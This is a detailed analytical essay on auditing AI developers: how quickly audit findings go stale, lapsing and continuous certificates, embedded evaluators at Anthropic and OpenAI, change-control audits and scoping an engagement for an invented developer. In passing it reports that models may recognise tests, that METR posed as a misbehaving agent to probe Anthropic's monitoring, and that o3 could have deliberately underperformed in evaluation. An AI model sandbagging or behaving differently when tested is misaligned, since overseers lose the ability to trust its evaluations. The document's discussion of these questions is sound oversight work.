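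| Continuous monitoring | Whatever the software measures, up to its latest reading | When a reading crosses a threshold or the readings stop |

Suppose an auditor is checking how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. A report dated 1 March stays true but is of little use once the developer installs a new model on 20 March. A report covering January to December requires her to test versions from across the year, and readers get the result only after the year ends. If her conclusion applies only until the developer next changes the weights, readers can rely on it until then, provided someone tells them when the change happens. If her software asks the chatbot 500 questions about medicines every night, readers get a current answer about medicines but learn nothing about its legal advice.

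### How long a report stays current

Suppose an audit begins on the day of a model's release and takes a weeks, and the developer keeps the model in service for L weeks. The report is then current for:

useful life = L − a

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April 2026, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026) covered the launch the next day. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 14 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies companies' announcements. That is 174 days, or about 25 weeks, so a 12-week audit would have left:

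25 − 12 = 13 weeks

The auditor would have finished on 16 July, a week after OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship. Her report on GPT-5.5 would have come out when many readers wanted to know about the newer model.

GPT-5.5's time in ChatGPT was fairly typical. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and retired it on 13 February 2026, after about 27 weeks. GPT-5.2 arrived in December 2025 and lasted about 26 weeks, until 12 June 2026 (Tech Dev Notes, *ChatGPT Web*, 2026). GPT-5.1 lasted about 17 weeks, so a 12-week audit that began at its release would have ended five weeks before its retirement. A few older models, such as o3, stayed for more than a year, though few people used them by the end.

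An auditor doesn't know L when she starts. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The Decoder reported notice periods of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. A 12-week (84-day) audit of GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 could therefore have started before the announcement and finished after the model was withdrawn.

L also depends on the audited object. On 28 May, five weeks after GPT-5.5's launch, OpenAI removed canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, from the GPT-5.5 models in ChatGPT. For an auditor of the configured system, L was therefore 5 weeks, and the useful life was:

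5 − 12 = −7 weeks

Her report would have described a configuration that had disappeared seven weeks before she finished. But a business that used GPT-5.5 through the API could have relied on tests of the weights for more than 25 weeks, because the October retirement didn't affect the API.

An auditor can lengthen the useful life of an audit by starting before release. With a six-week head start, a 12-week audit of GPT-5.5 would have left 19 weeks of useful life. But the developer may still be training the model then, and she may end up testing a weaker checkpoint than the one released, as AISI apparently did with Mythos Preview. She can also work faster. A four-week audit started at release would have left 21 weeks, but it would have produced less evidence.

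### Separate schedules and lapsing certificates

Brundage and colleagues would sort the parts of a developer by how quickly they change and match the frequency of checks to that speed, rather than set one audit period for everything. Governance, safety culture, security and release approval procedures change slowly, so the auditor would examine them in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents happen at identifiable moments, and each can prompt a review. API behaviour, configuration and the ways people use a product can change on any day, so software has to watch them continuously and alert the auditor when the system leaves the range she certified. A part that changes slowly may still need frequent checks if a failure there would be severe.

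This suits an AI developer better than a single annual report, but it makes it hard to say how long an overall verdict holds. Suppose the auditor concludes that a product is well protected, based on a governance review valid for a year and a test of the current filter. If the developer retunes the filter in week three, the verdict loses part of its support, although the governance review remains valid for another 49 weeks. The auditor would do better to publish the two findings separately, each with its own expiry.

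A certificate that lapses when one of its stated conditions fails, as Brundage and colleagues propose, might work like this:

1. On 1 June, the auditor certifies that a chatbot refuses at least 99% of her test requests for help with explosives. The certificate holds while the developer uses a named snapshot, keeps the filter's threshold between 0.70 and 0.80 and doesn't let the chatbot run code. It expires on 30 November in any case.
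2. On 10 July, the developer moves the threshold from 0.75 to 0.72. This is within the range, so the certificate stands.
3. On 3 August, the developer lets the chatbot run code. The certificate lapses that day, although nobody has shown that the chatbot became less safe.
4. On 24 August, after three weeks of new tests, the auditor issues another certificate.

Readers had no valid certificate for three weeks. If the developer made six such changes a year, spaced well apart, the gaps would add up to:

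6 × 3 = 18 weeks, or about 35% of the year

The developer could avoid the gaps by waiting for the auditor before releasing each feature, but a company racing its competitors won't want to wait three weeks six times a year. Brundage and colleagues ask companies to warn auditors of coming changes and caution auditors against over-reacting. They would allow an auditor to flag or downgrade a certificate while she reviews the change. A flag is fairer to the developer, but the hospital must then decide whether to keep using the chatbot.

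The list of conditions is also hard to write. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed on what should trigger re-certification, such as how large a change in capability. Financial auditors have thresholds for material errors, and certificates in aviation and information security depend on conditions continuing to hold. But AI developers may update their products far more often than those industries do, and the effects can be subtle or gradual. Two careful auditors could therefore write different lists for the same chatbot. A published list is still useful because readers can see what it leaves out, and the expiry date limits the damage from a change that neither auditor thought to include.

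### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance, which they call AI Assurance Levels, also differ in cost and in the conclusions they can support.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of tests through the API found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
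| 2, moderate | Months at least | About $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The auditor can see every major training run, and computing records rule out hidden runs above an agreed size |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evidence from the hardware confirms that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even if it tried to cheat |

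Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose and very uncertain estimates. They thought level 1 was already achievable in January 2026 and expected level 2 by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027 if large investments began soon.

Moving from level 1 to level 2 makes the timing problem worse, because the auditor gains confidence by taking longer. Suppose a level 2 audit of GPT-5.5 had taken 20 weeks. The model would then have had only five weeks of service left in ChatGPT, so at $1 million the developer would have paid $200,000 for each week the report was current. A 12-week audit at level 1, at $450,000, would have cost about $35,000 for each such week. This comparison is a little unfair to level 2, where the auditor also examines company practices that outlast any one model and checks that the models she tests are the ones in use. At level 3 she stays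 for years, so her report can be both thorough and current.

Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. The Illinois law requires audits of companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. For a small company that adapts someone else's model for schools, $300,000 could be more than it spent on the product. In either case, a shortage of qualified auditors may be a tighter limit than money.

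### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois has chosen a fixed period for audits, and will require an outside audit every year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by lawyers at the firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must check compliance and assess the company's internal controls for it. The report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

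Suppose an audit covers all of 2028, the auditor delivers her report in March 2029, and the company publishes it in April. If the next report comes out a year later, readers will still be using the first one in early April 2030, when its oldest evidence is 27 months old. If the company changed its text models as often as OpenAI did in 2026, it would have released or altered one on about 65 dates in those 27 months.

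This delay would be unreasonable for a test of weights, but it is more tolerable for the Illinois audit, which examines whether a company followed its published safety framework. A finding that the company did so throughout 2028 remains true whatever it releases in 2029. Readers who treat the audit report as a verdict on the company's latest model make an abstraction error. The law may encourage this error slightly, because it requires the developer to keep each audit report for the life of "the model" plus five years. That wording doesn't fit well when the report covers a company with a dozen models.

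A developer that skips its first audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate a level 2 audit costs. Each later violation can bring a penalty of up to $3 million. For companies of this size, the embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine.

### Updating a report when its reasons fail

The EU's voluntary code of practice uses both events and a schedule to determine when a developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must update the report if further training, a new tool, a serious incident or anything else materially undermines its reasons for accepting a model's risk. If the developer plans the change itself, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't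 changed.

Finishing the update first closes the gap that opened on 3 August in the chatbot example, but it delays the release. The six-month rule is a useful backstop for events that nobody noticed, but it is slow. For GPT-5.5, six months would have ended on 23 October, nine days after the model had left ChatGPT, so in practice the event rule would have had to trigger most updates. The developer also writes these reports itself. The AI Office can question them, but unless an outsider checks the justification, the developer decides when its own reasoning has failed.

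According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR has reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports over the past year. These reviews provide an outside opinion but lengthen the process by weeks. METR's review of the August report arrived 113 days after the date the report covered. If Anthropic issued a new Risk Report every 26 weeks, a review that took this long would be current for about ten weeks.

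### Certificates that software keeps alive

ETSI, a European standards body, has written the most detailed rules for continuous assessment. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The company lists the laws, standards and internal policies that its AI system has to meet.
2. It turns each requirement into measurements with thresholds. Other interested parties, such as an outside auditor, review and approve this plan.
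3. Software collects evidence, such as log files and samples of data, compares it with the thresholds and reports whether the system conforms.
4. The cycle repeats on a schedule and after system updates. It also repeats after warning signs, such as a drop in performance or a shift in the data the system receives.
5. If the company wants a certificate, a certification body can connect its own software to this stream of evidence. The software may then renew or withdraw the certificate automatically.

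ETSI calls the result a "living certificate". The AI Act doesn't require one, though ETSI expects future European standards to call for continuous assessment.

Regulators have good reasons to want something like this. In an April 2026 letter, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority criticised banks, insurers and pension trustees for relying on point-in-time checks of models that change and degrade. But Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, points out that ETSI's process begins with such a check. Someone has to examine the measurements and thresholds on a particular day and decide whether they are good evidence for the company's claims. The monitoring software can't do this because nobody has yet established its own reliability. Brown calls this the bootstrapping problem. He runs BABL AI, a firm that sells such examinations, but his argument doesn't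 depend on who carries them out.

The approval needs repeating only when there are "significant changes" to the system, its data or its requirements. Continuous assessment therefore faces the same disagreement over which changes are material as the lapsing certificate does. The thresholds an auditor approved for one set of weights may mean little for the next.

Monitoring also misses problems that nobody decided to measure. In one of ETSI's examples, software checks a support-ticket assistant for leaks of personal information. If the assistant began inventing refund policies, those checks would not detect it. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it launched the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so a living certificate based on its launch tests would probably have stayed valid throughout the episode. ETSI assumes that a company can turn requirements into consistent measurements for any type of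 AI system. That is plausible for leaks of personal information in support tickets, but much less plausible for whether a general-purpose model would help start a war.

False alarms are a nuisance in the hourly tests for changed models, but they do more harm here because each one could withdraw a certificate. If the software takes 50 measurements a day, and each has a 0.1% probability of crossing its threshold by chance, it would withdraw the certificate about 18 times a year for no reason, and customers would soon stop paying attention. Stricter thresholds would again miss brief faults, so having a person review each alarm within hours is a better compromise than automatic withdrawal.

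Under ETSI's rules, the company is liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, and the certification body is responsible for judging it impartially. This division is clear, but it leaves the auditor dependent on a feed that the company runs, so someone still has to visit occasionally to confirm that the feed is connected to the system customers use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

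In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the other signatories. Anthropic says the signatories agreed to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". The choice between the two matters because an auditor needs agreed criteria and has to reach a conclusion against them, while an evaluator can just investigate and publish the findings. So far Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly announced evaluators.

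Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thought those redactions were justified.

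METR is the only organisation in the top tier of Anthropic's scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR, but both can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers should check the tier before relying on a favourable finding, because an unfavourable one from the lowest tier might never be published.

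OpenAI took longer and has so far done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, for what it calls a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and thinks the arrangement plausibly satisfies the accord. But he argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, and notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the promise.

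The strongest argument for a permanent team is that it can examine risks before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to make this case. Apollo also worries that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a final test may prove little. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this and has since become one, but its point about timing is right.

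A team that stays also shortens a, because it doesn't have to negotiate access or learn the company's tools again for every model. If it could assess a model in three weeks, an audit of a release like GPT-5.5 would have 22 weeks of useful life instead of 13. METR's November report on Anthropic came out much sooner after the work ended than its four-company report had, but the November report was narrower, and other factors may also have helped.

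Six people may not be enough. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR's arrangement resembles level 3 in being continuous, but a level 3 auditor could examine anything and would work alongside several other accredited auditors. Krell advises treating the findings as those of a pilot, which seems sound.

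Constant presence can also weaken evaluators' independence. They share an office with the people they assess, come to like them and may hope to work there one day. They also need the company's goodwill, since the pledge is voluntary. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company deals with the most obvious conflict. The terms on publication protect what METR writes, but they can't prevent a researcher from gradually ceasing to ask awkward questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. From level 3 upwards, they also want someone other than the company to fund the audit. Financial auditing also uses rotation, with American law barring a lead partner from auditing the same public company for more than five years in a row. Five years is a long time in AI, so METR might replace one or two of its six researchers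 every few months, though each newcomer would have to learn how the company works.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly. This would help with the audit period, because each claim can have its own date and conditions. Between reports, however, readers would not know whether earlier conclusions still hold. If METR publishes nothing about Anthropic for three months, its conclusions may still hold, or the team may have found a problem and still be investigating it. METR could remove much of this doubt by publishing a short monthly notice that lists which of its published conclusions it still stands behind, even if it stands behind all of them.

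## Auditing the developer's change controls

Even with a monthly notice from METR, readers would depend on an outsider who has to keep up with the developer. In older industries, auditors often examine a company's change controls, the procedures by which it approves, tests, records and reverses changes to its software, rather than re-examine every version. If the procedures are sound and staff follow them, auditors have some reason to trust versions they never tested.

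### The accountants' shortcut

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, allows a method called benchmarking for controls that run entirely in software. An auditor can rely on one good test of such a control for longer, because a program generally doesn't fail from tiredness, as a clerk who checks invoices may.

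Suppose a bank's program calculates the interest owed to savers. Benchmarking would work like this:

1. In the first year, the auditor establishes a baseline. She recalculates the interest on a sample of accounts and confirms that the program got it right.
2. In the second year, she verifies that the program has not changed. One kind of evidence is a reliable report of the date on which programmers last compiled it, which means turning the code into the version that runs.
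3. She also tests the bank's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations. If staff could alter the program without leaving a trace, an old date on the report would prove little.
4. If both checks succeed, she may conclude that the calculation still works, without repeating the first year's tests of it.

She must also consider the files, tables and settings that the program depends on, such as a table of interest rates. At 3%, savings of $12,000 earn this much in 30 days:

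12,000 × 0.03 × 30 ÷ 365 = $29.59

If someone types 4% into the table, the same program pays $39.45. A program can also become unreliable because its inputs change. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for a file that contains only positive amounts. The control stops being effective once negative amounts appear.

For these reasons, the auditor has to renew her baseline periodically. The PCAOB sets no interval, but the consultancy Protiviti (2022) considers renewing it every three years generally appropriate, or sooner if the configuration changes significantly.

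### Certifying how carmakers update software

Vehicle regulators face a harder version of the problem because carmakers now send new software to cars that people already own. UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in January 2021, provides for two approvals, one for the carmaker's procedures and one for each type of vehicle (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2021, Spanish text in the EU's official journal).

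A national authority assesses the carmaker's software update management system. In the Netherlands, this assessment is an audit, according to *Software updates*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. The authority or its technical service also tests a vehicle to confirm that the carmaker has done what it documented.

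*UN Regulation No. 156* (Glama's copy of the English text) requires a carmaker that wants to update its steering software to work out which other systems depend on it, whether the update affects anything regulators have approved, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. The carmaker must also record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed its tests. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

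The regulation also provides for an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation concerned. Steering comes under Regulation No. 79, so its identifier would be an R79SWIN. The carmaker must change the identifier when an update leads to a new or extended approval, but can keep it for a smaller repair. Each identifier has an auditable register that lists all the relevant software before and after every update, with version numbers and data such as hashes for checking that the files are intact.

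An AI developer could usefully copy this arrangement. A hash of the weights changes too easily, and a product name too rarely, to show which approval applies, whereas an RXSWIN changes when the approval does. If a chatbot had such a number, customers could look up which audit covered their version, and the auditor could use the register to see every change between audits.

The carmaker is the first to judge whether an update affects an approval, and it has an interest in the answer. It must notify the authority of changes that affect the vehicle type's technical performance or required documents. The authority then decides whether the existing approval still holds or whether to require another test report.

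Splitting the two approvals between authorities can also cause problems. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, records that in 2026 Germany reported a case in which assessment and enforcement were difficult because one authority had certified the management system and another had approved the vehicle. Germany proposed that one authority do both. British officials objected that a management system covers a carmaker's whole organisation, so the proposal would have huge consequences for companies that use several authorities. AI auditing could have the same problem if one firm certified a developer's procedures and another tested its models.

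### Standards and proposals for AI developers

AI's closest equivalent to the carmakers' certificate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. Accredited outside bodies can certify a company against it. Such certification began only in 2024 or 2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, describes the evidence on adoption as thin.

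The standard's clause headed "Planning of changes" concerns changes to the management system, according to Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a vendor's summary. An auditor could easily misread the heading as covering model updates, but evidence about the models comes under other headings. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links version-control records, and the history of each model and its data, to the standard's clauses on documented information and risk treatment.

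*CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for applying the standard to physical systems such as robotaxis, points out that conformity is a finding about the management system, so a certificate does not show a customer that a deployed system is safe or secure.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, look at the developer from the inside. An internal auditor works for the company or under contract to it but reports to the board, so she can follow changes all year with more access than most outsiders get. They sort her work into three levels:

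| Level | What she examines | How fast the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, refusals and the reliability of filters | Quickly |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly |
| Governance | Who may approve a release, override a decision or escalate a concern | Slowest |

Change controls are attractive to audit because they belong mostly to the lower two rows, so a finding about who must approve a release can outlast several models. However, the ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and a company in a hurry can rewrite its approval rules quickly. Gomez and colleagues also found little evidence that existing outside assurance covers developers' organisational controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

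### What the auditor would examine

At an AI developer, an auditor of change controls would look for at least six things:

| Control | Evidence | A fault she might find |
|---|---|---|
| Register of models and configurations | A list of the weights, prompts, filters and tools in use, with hashes, owners and dates | A model on the servers with no entry |
| Approval gate | Written criteria, and the names and times of approvals, refusals and overrides | An engineer who can change a live prompt alone |
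| Tests before release | Test plans, raw results, and pass marks set beforehand | Results from a different checkpoint |
| Staged rollout | The share of users at each step, and what staff checked before the next one | An update that reached everyone within an hour |
| Rollback | Saved versions and records of practice runs | Old weights without the system prompt that went with them |
| Logs | Entries made automatically as each step happens | Entries that staff wrote weeks later for the auditor |

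Good logs matter to every other row of the table. *Soei* (2026), a paper on recording the work of AI agents that write software, found that real logs lacked some of the history an auditor would need, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. An auditor should therefore inspect the logging before the audit period begins, while the developer can still fix it.

The auditor should also ask how often the developer has rejected a change at the approval gate. If the developer has approved every request for a year, its engineering may be excellent, but the approval step may also be a formality.

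### Following one change from request to release

To find out whether the controls work, the auditor picks particular changes and follows each through the records. Suppose she selects an update to a chatbot's weights that reached all customers on 14 May:

1. **Request.** On 28 April, a product manager asked for shorter answers. The request names the model and the risks that staff considered.
2. **Classification.** An engineer marked it as a change to weights. Under the developer's rules, the new version must pass nine sets of tests.
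3. **Training.** The log gives the data, the settings and the hash of the finished checkpoint, which begins 7c1. Training ended on 6 May.
4. **Tests.** All nine sets have passing results. But the results for two of them, including medical advice, belong to a checkpoint from 4 May whose hash begins 2f9. The engineers trained the model for two more days and did not repeat those tests.
5. **Approval.** Two managers signed on the morning of 12 May. Their form lists nine passes and doesn't mention the second checkpoint.
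6. **Rollout.** The update went to 1% of users later on 12 May, 10% on 13 May and everyone on 14 May, with the required 24 hours between steps.
7. **Rollback and register.** The developer kept the old weights with their prompt and filters. The register lists 7c1, which matches the hash on the servers.

The auditor has found that the developer released a version that had not passed two required tests. She could establish this without knowing whether the chatbot gives bad medical advice. She would ask the developer to run the missing tests on 7c1, and she would then find out whether the mistake was common.

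An auditor who samples changes from the developer's register will miss any change that nobody registered. She should also take hashes of the weights, prompts and filters on the live servers and look for the change request that matches each one. When someone bypassed xAI's review and rewrote Grok's prompt in May 2025, there may have been no request to find, but a check that started from the live prompt could have revealed the change.

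If a developer made 130 changes in a year and 13 of them skipped a step, an auditor who traces 25 at random would miss all 13 slightly more than 5% of the time. That risk may be tolerable for small adjustments to prompts, but one bad update can reach hundreds of millions of people. The auditor should therefore trace every change made to the model's weights or main safeguards and sample only the rest.

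### Why the accountants' shortcut transfers badly

Benchmarking assumes that an unchanged program will keep behaving as before, and that if someone changes it, a competent person can read the code and see what is different.

The first assumption holds reasonably well for a fixed snapshot, provided the auditor treats prompts, filters and serving software as the accountant treats the table of interest rates. But users and attackers keep changing what they type. Gomez and colleagues rate model-level findings as likely to go out of date quickly, partly because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. A model that resisted every known jailbreak in March may fail against a new one in June with the same weights, much as the accounting program fails when negative amounts appear.

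Benchmarking also suits most chatbots poorly under the PCAOB's criteria. The PCAOB considers it better suited to a control that the auditor can match to a defined program, that changes little from period to period, and that has reliable records of when its program was last compiled. A developer with good hashes could meet the first and third criteria. But OpenAI changes its text models so often that an auditor who applied the criteria carefully would rarely use benchmarking for them.

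The second assumption fails more completely. If a programmer changes a line of a bank's code so that a late fee applies after 60 days instead of 30, anyone who reads the line can see that customers who are 45 days late will no longer owe the fee. The equivalent comparison for a weight update is a list of billions of numbers that each changed slightly. Even if the training log is complete and accurate about the data, the settings and the purpose, an auditor can't work out from it how the model will answer a question about medicines.

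Ordinary code is less readable than this contrast implies. Large programs surprise even their programmers, and Anthropic's engineers exposed a compiler flaw in 2025 by removing an ordinary workaround. Good programmers also rely on tests, but they can often confine a change to one part of a program and show that the other parts don't use it. Regulation No. 156 relies on this when it requires carmakers to identify which systems depend on the one they are updating. Nobody can yet divide a model's weights that neatly, as Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code showed.

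The approval gate therefore depends almost entirely on the tests behind it. Suppose a developer makes 24 updates a year, each has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, and the tests catch 60% of such faults. The chance that a given update is faulty and still gets through is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. Over the year, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%

An auditor who traced all 24 updates would find that staff had followed every rule. If staff skipped the tests for a random tenth of updates, the chance of a fault getting through would rise to only about 43%. If they tested every update and the tests caught 90% of faults, it would fall to about 11%. These invented numbers show how a developer can gain more by improving weak tests than by applying them to every update.

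### What process evidence can support

Defenders of process audits can reply that many failures are simpler than this. Someone skips a test, tests the wrong checkpoint or changes a prompt without permission. Records often reveal lapses that tests of the finished model may never reveal. Developers also make public promises about testing, and someone has to check whether they keep them.

Process evidence can expose some missing tests. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) proposes linking each measurement to the risk it addresses and the policy behind it. In its example, a credit model scores 0.65 on a fairness ratio that should be at least 0.80, and links connect that result to the planned remedy, the risk of gender discrimination and the company's policy. An auditor could also start from the listed risks and look for any with no measurement attached. Before the GPT-4o update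 of April 2025, she might have noticed that no launch test covered flattery, provided somebody had listed it as a risk.

After this work, the auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer recorded its changes to a named service from January to June, ran the tests its procedures required on the versions it released, and obtained approval before releasing them, except in the cases she lists. That conclusion covers every version in the period, including ones that have since disappeared, but it doesn't establish that any of them was safe. To make a claim about safety, an auditor also has to test the models.

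A developer can also earn a clean report by promising very little. If its procedures require only one easy test, readers learn almost nothing from perfect compliance. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's, and they warn against audits becoming a checkbox exercise.

The auditor can also test the gate itself. She could have ten checkpoints trained with deliberate faults, mix them with sound ones, and submit them all without warning the staff who run the tests. METR did something similar when its researcher posed as a misbehaving agent to test Anthropic's monitoring. If the gate stopped eight of the ten faulty checkpoints, its true detection rate for faults of that kind could be from about 44% to 97%. That range is wide and covers only the kinds of fault she planted, but it would still give readers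 some measure of how much protection the developer's approval provides.

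## Which scoping rules survive, with a worked engagement

An auditor can slip faulty checkpoints into a developer's approval process only if the developer has agreed in writing. The same agreement sets what the auditor examines, for how long, and who may rely on the result. Auditors already have well-tried wording for most of these points. Going through one agreement clause by clause helps test whether AI forces them to rework scoping.

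### One developer, two scopes

Fernhill, an invented developer, sells a large model, X, and a small one, Y, through a chat product called Fernhill Chat. The product's router sends up to a fifth of questions to Y. Other companies use X through an API, and some pay Fernhill to fine-tune it on their data, which has produced 400 variants so far. Fernhill's staff write code with Heron, a model that nobody outside the company has used. On the first of each month, Fernhill replaces the weights of X and Y but keeps the names.

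Fernhill claims that Fernhill Chat gives dangerous advice about medicines in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. A group of hospitals wants to offer the product to patients and asks for an audit first. In February 2027, Fernhill and the auditor could agree on a scope that reads, in full, "Model X, 2027". Or they could agree on this:

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Object | Fernhill Chat running the March 2027 snapshots of X and Y, and each later monthly pair once the auditor has tested it and added its hashes to the annex |
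| Boundary | Fernhill's own system prompt, medium or high effort, a filter threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, at most 20% of questions routed to Y, and no tools |
| Criteria | Dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations typical of patients, as pharmacists judge them using a published guide |
| Period | 1 March to 31 August 2027 |
| Access | The auditor gets each pair of snapshots ten working days before release and can take hashes from the live servers |
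| Exclusions | API use, customers' fine-tuned variants, Heron and any later internal model. The report gives each one's share of customer requests and describes what the internal models can access |
| Changes | Fernhill reports planned changes, including new internal models, ten working days ahead, and urgent ones within 24 hours. New weights, a new tool, a setting outside the boundary, or customer traffic sent to an excluded model calls for new tests |
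| Events after the period | Fernhill keeps reporting changes until the finding expires, and keeps the August versions running for the hospitals until then. The auditor maintains a public status page |
| Reliance and expiry | The hospitals may rely on the finding for versions that the status page lists as current. It lapses wherever Fernhill makes a change that calls for new tests, and everywhere on 30 November 2027 |

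### Object and boundary

The IAASB's rule that an auditor must be able to identify her subject is enough to reject "Model X, 2027" as a description of what is being audited. At least six sets of weights will have that name between March and August, and the 400 customer variants arguably have it too. An accountant who knew nothing about AI could find this out by asking Fernhill's engineers how often the model changes.

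The rule doesn't solve one problem with the longer object clause. When the auditor signs in February, Fernhill has trained the March snapshots but not the other five pairs. An auditor of a cloud company also signs before programmers have written the software they will release in July, but she reports on the company's controls, which she can already examine. The hospitals want to know how the chatbot behaves, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The clause therefore sets out how a snapshot enters the audit instead of listing every snapshot in advance.

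Fernhill might still release a different checkpoint from the one the auditor tested. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* concedes that verifying a close match is difficult, but here she can compare her hashes with those on the live servers.

Cloud auditors already base the boundary on a company's description of its system. With AI, each setting that the description permits can make the result less certain. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), warns that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, introduces many more sources of variance. Fernhill's boundary is therefore narrow. It suits hospitals that can do without web search, but a business that depends on search would learn little from the report.

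The scope also has to specify what kind of user the auditor has in mind. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), notes that some evaluations represent a typical user while others target specialists or people with bad intentions. Fernhill's test set represents ordinary patients, so the finding doesn't cover someone trying to trick the chatbot into recommending an overdose.

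### Criteria and period

Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that the IAASB's existing requirement for suitable criteria is very useful for AI because it forces people to be specific. Nobody can audit the claim that a system is fair, but an auditor can check whether its selection rates stay within a stated tolerance. AI has few recognised criteria, so most auditors use criteria written for the particular job and have to do more work to show that they are suitable. If Fernhill alone wrote the guide to dangerous advice, it could leave out the mistakes its chatbot makes most often. Publishing the guide lets the hospitals' own pharmacists look for such gaps.

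Brown also lists a question that the existing standard leaves open, which is how many answers make a sufficient sample when a system answers differently each time. For one version of Fernhill Chat, 3,000 conversations without any dangerous advice would support the claim with 95% confidence. But the audit covers six monthly versions, and each of the six conclusions has a 5% chance of being wrong. The confidence that all six are right could be as low as:

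1 − 6 × 0.05 = 70%

To be 95% confident in all six together, the auditor must allow each one only a sixth of the 5%. The number of clean conversations she needs for each version is then:

ln(0.05 ÷ 6) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 4,800

Reading 4,800 conversations at a minute each takes 80 hours. One pharmacist would need all ten working days between delivery and release, and would spend about half of every month on the audit.

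The auditor of a cloud company's controls can rely on one sample from the whole six months because the rule she is testing stays the same, but the Fernhill auditor needs a separate sample for each version.

### Access and exclusions

An auditor should refuse work under severe restrictions, but in AI audits milder restrictions can also change what a result means. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that an evaluator's access shapes her entire method. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3, it noted that it had limited access to information important for interpreting the results. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, METR also warned that the model could have deliberately underperformed and that the evaluation set-up was not robust to this.

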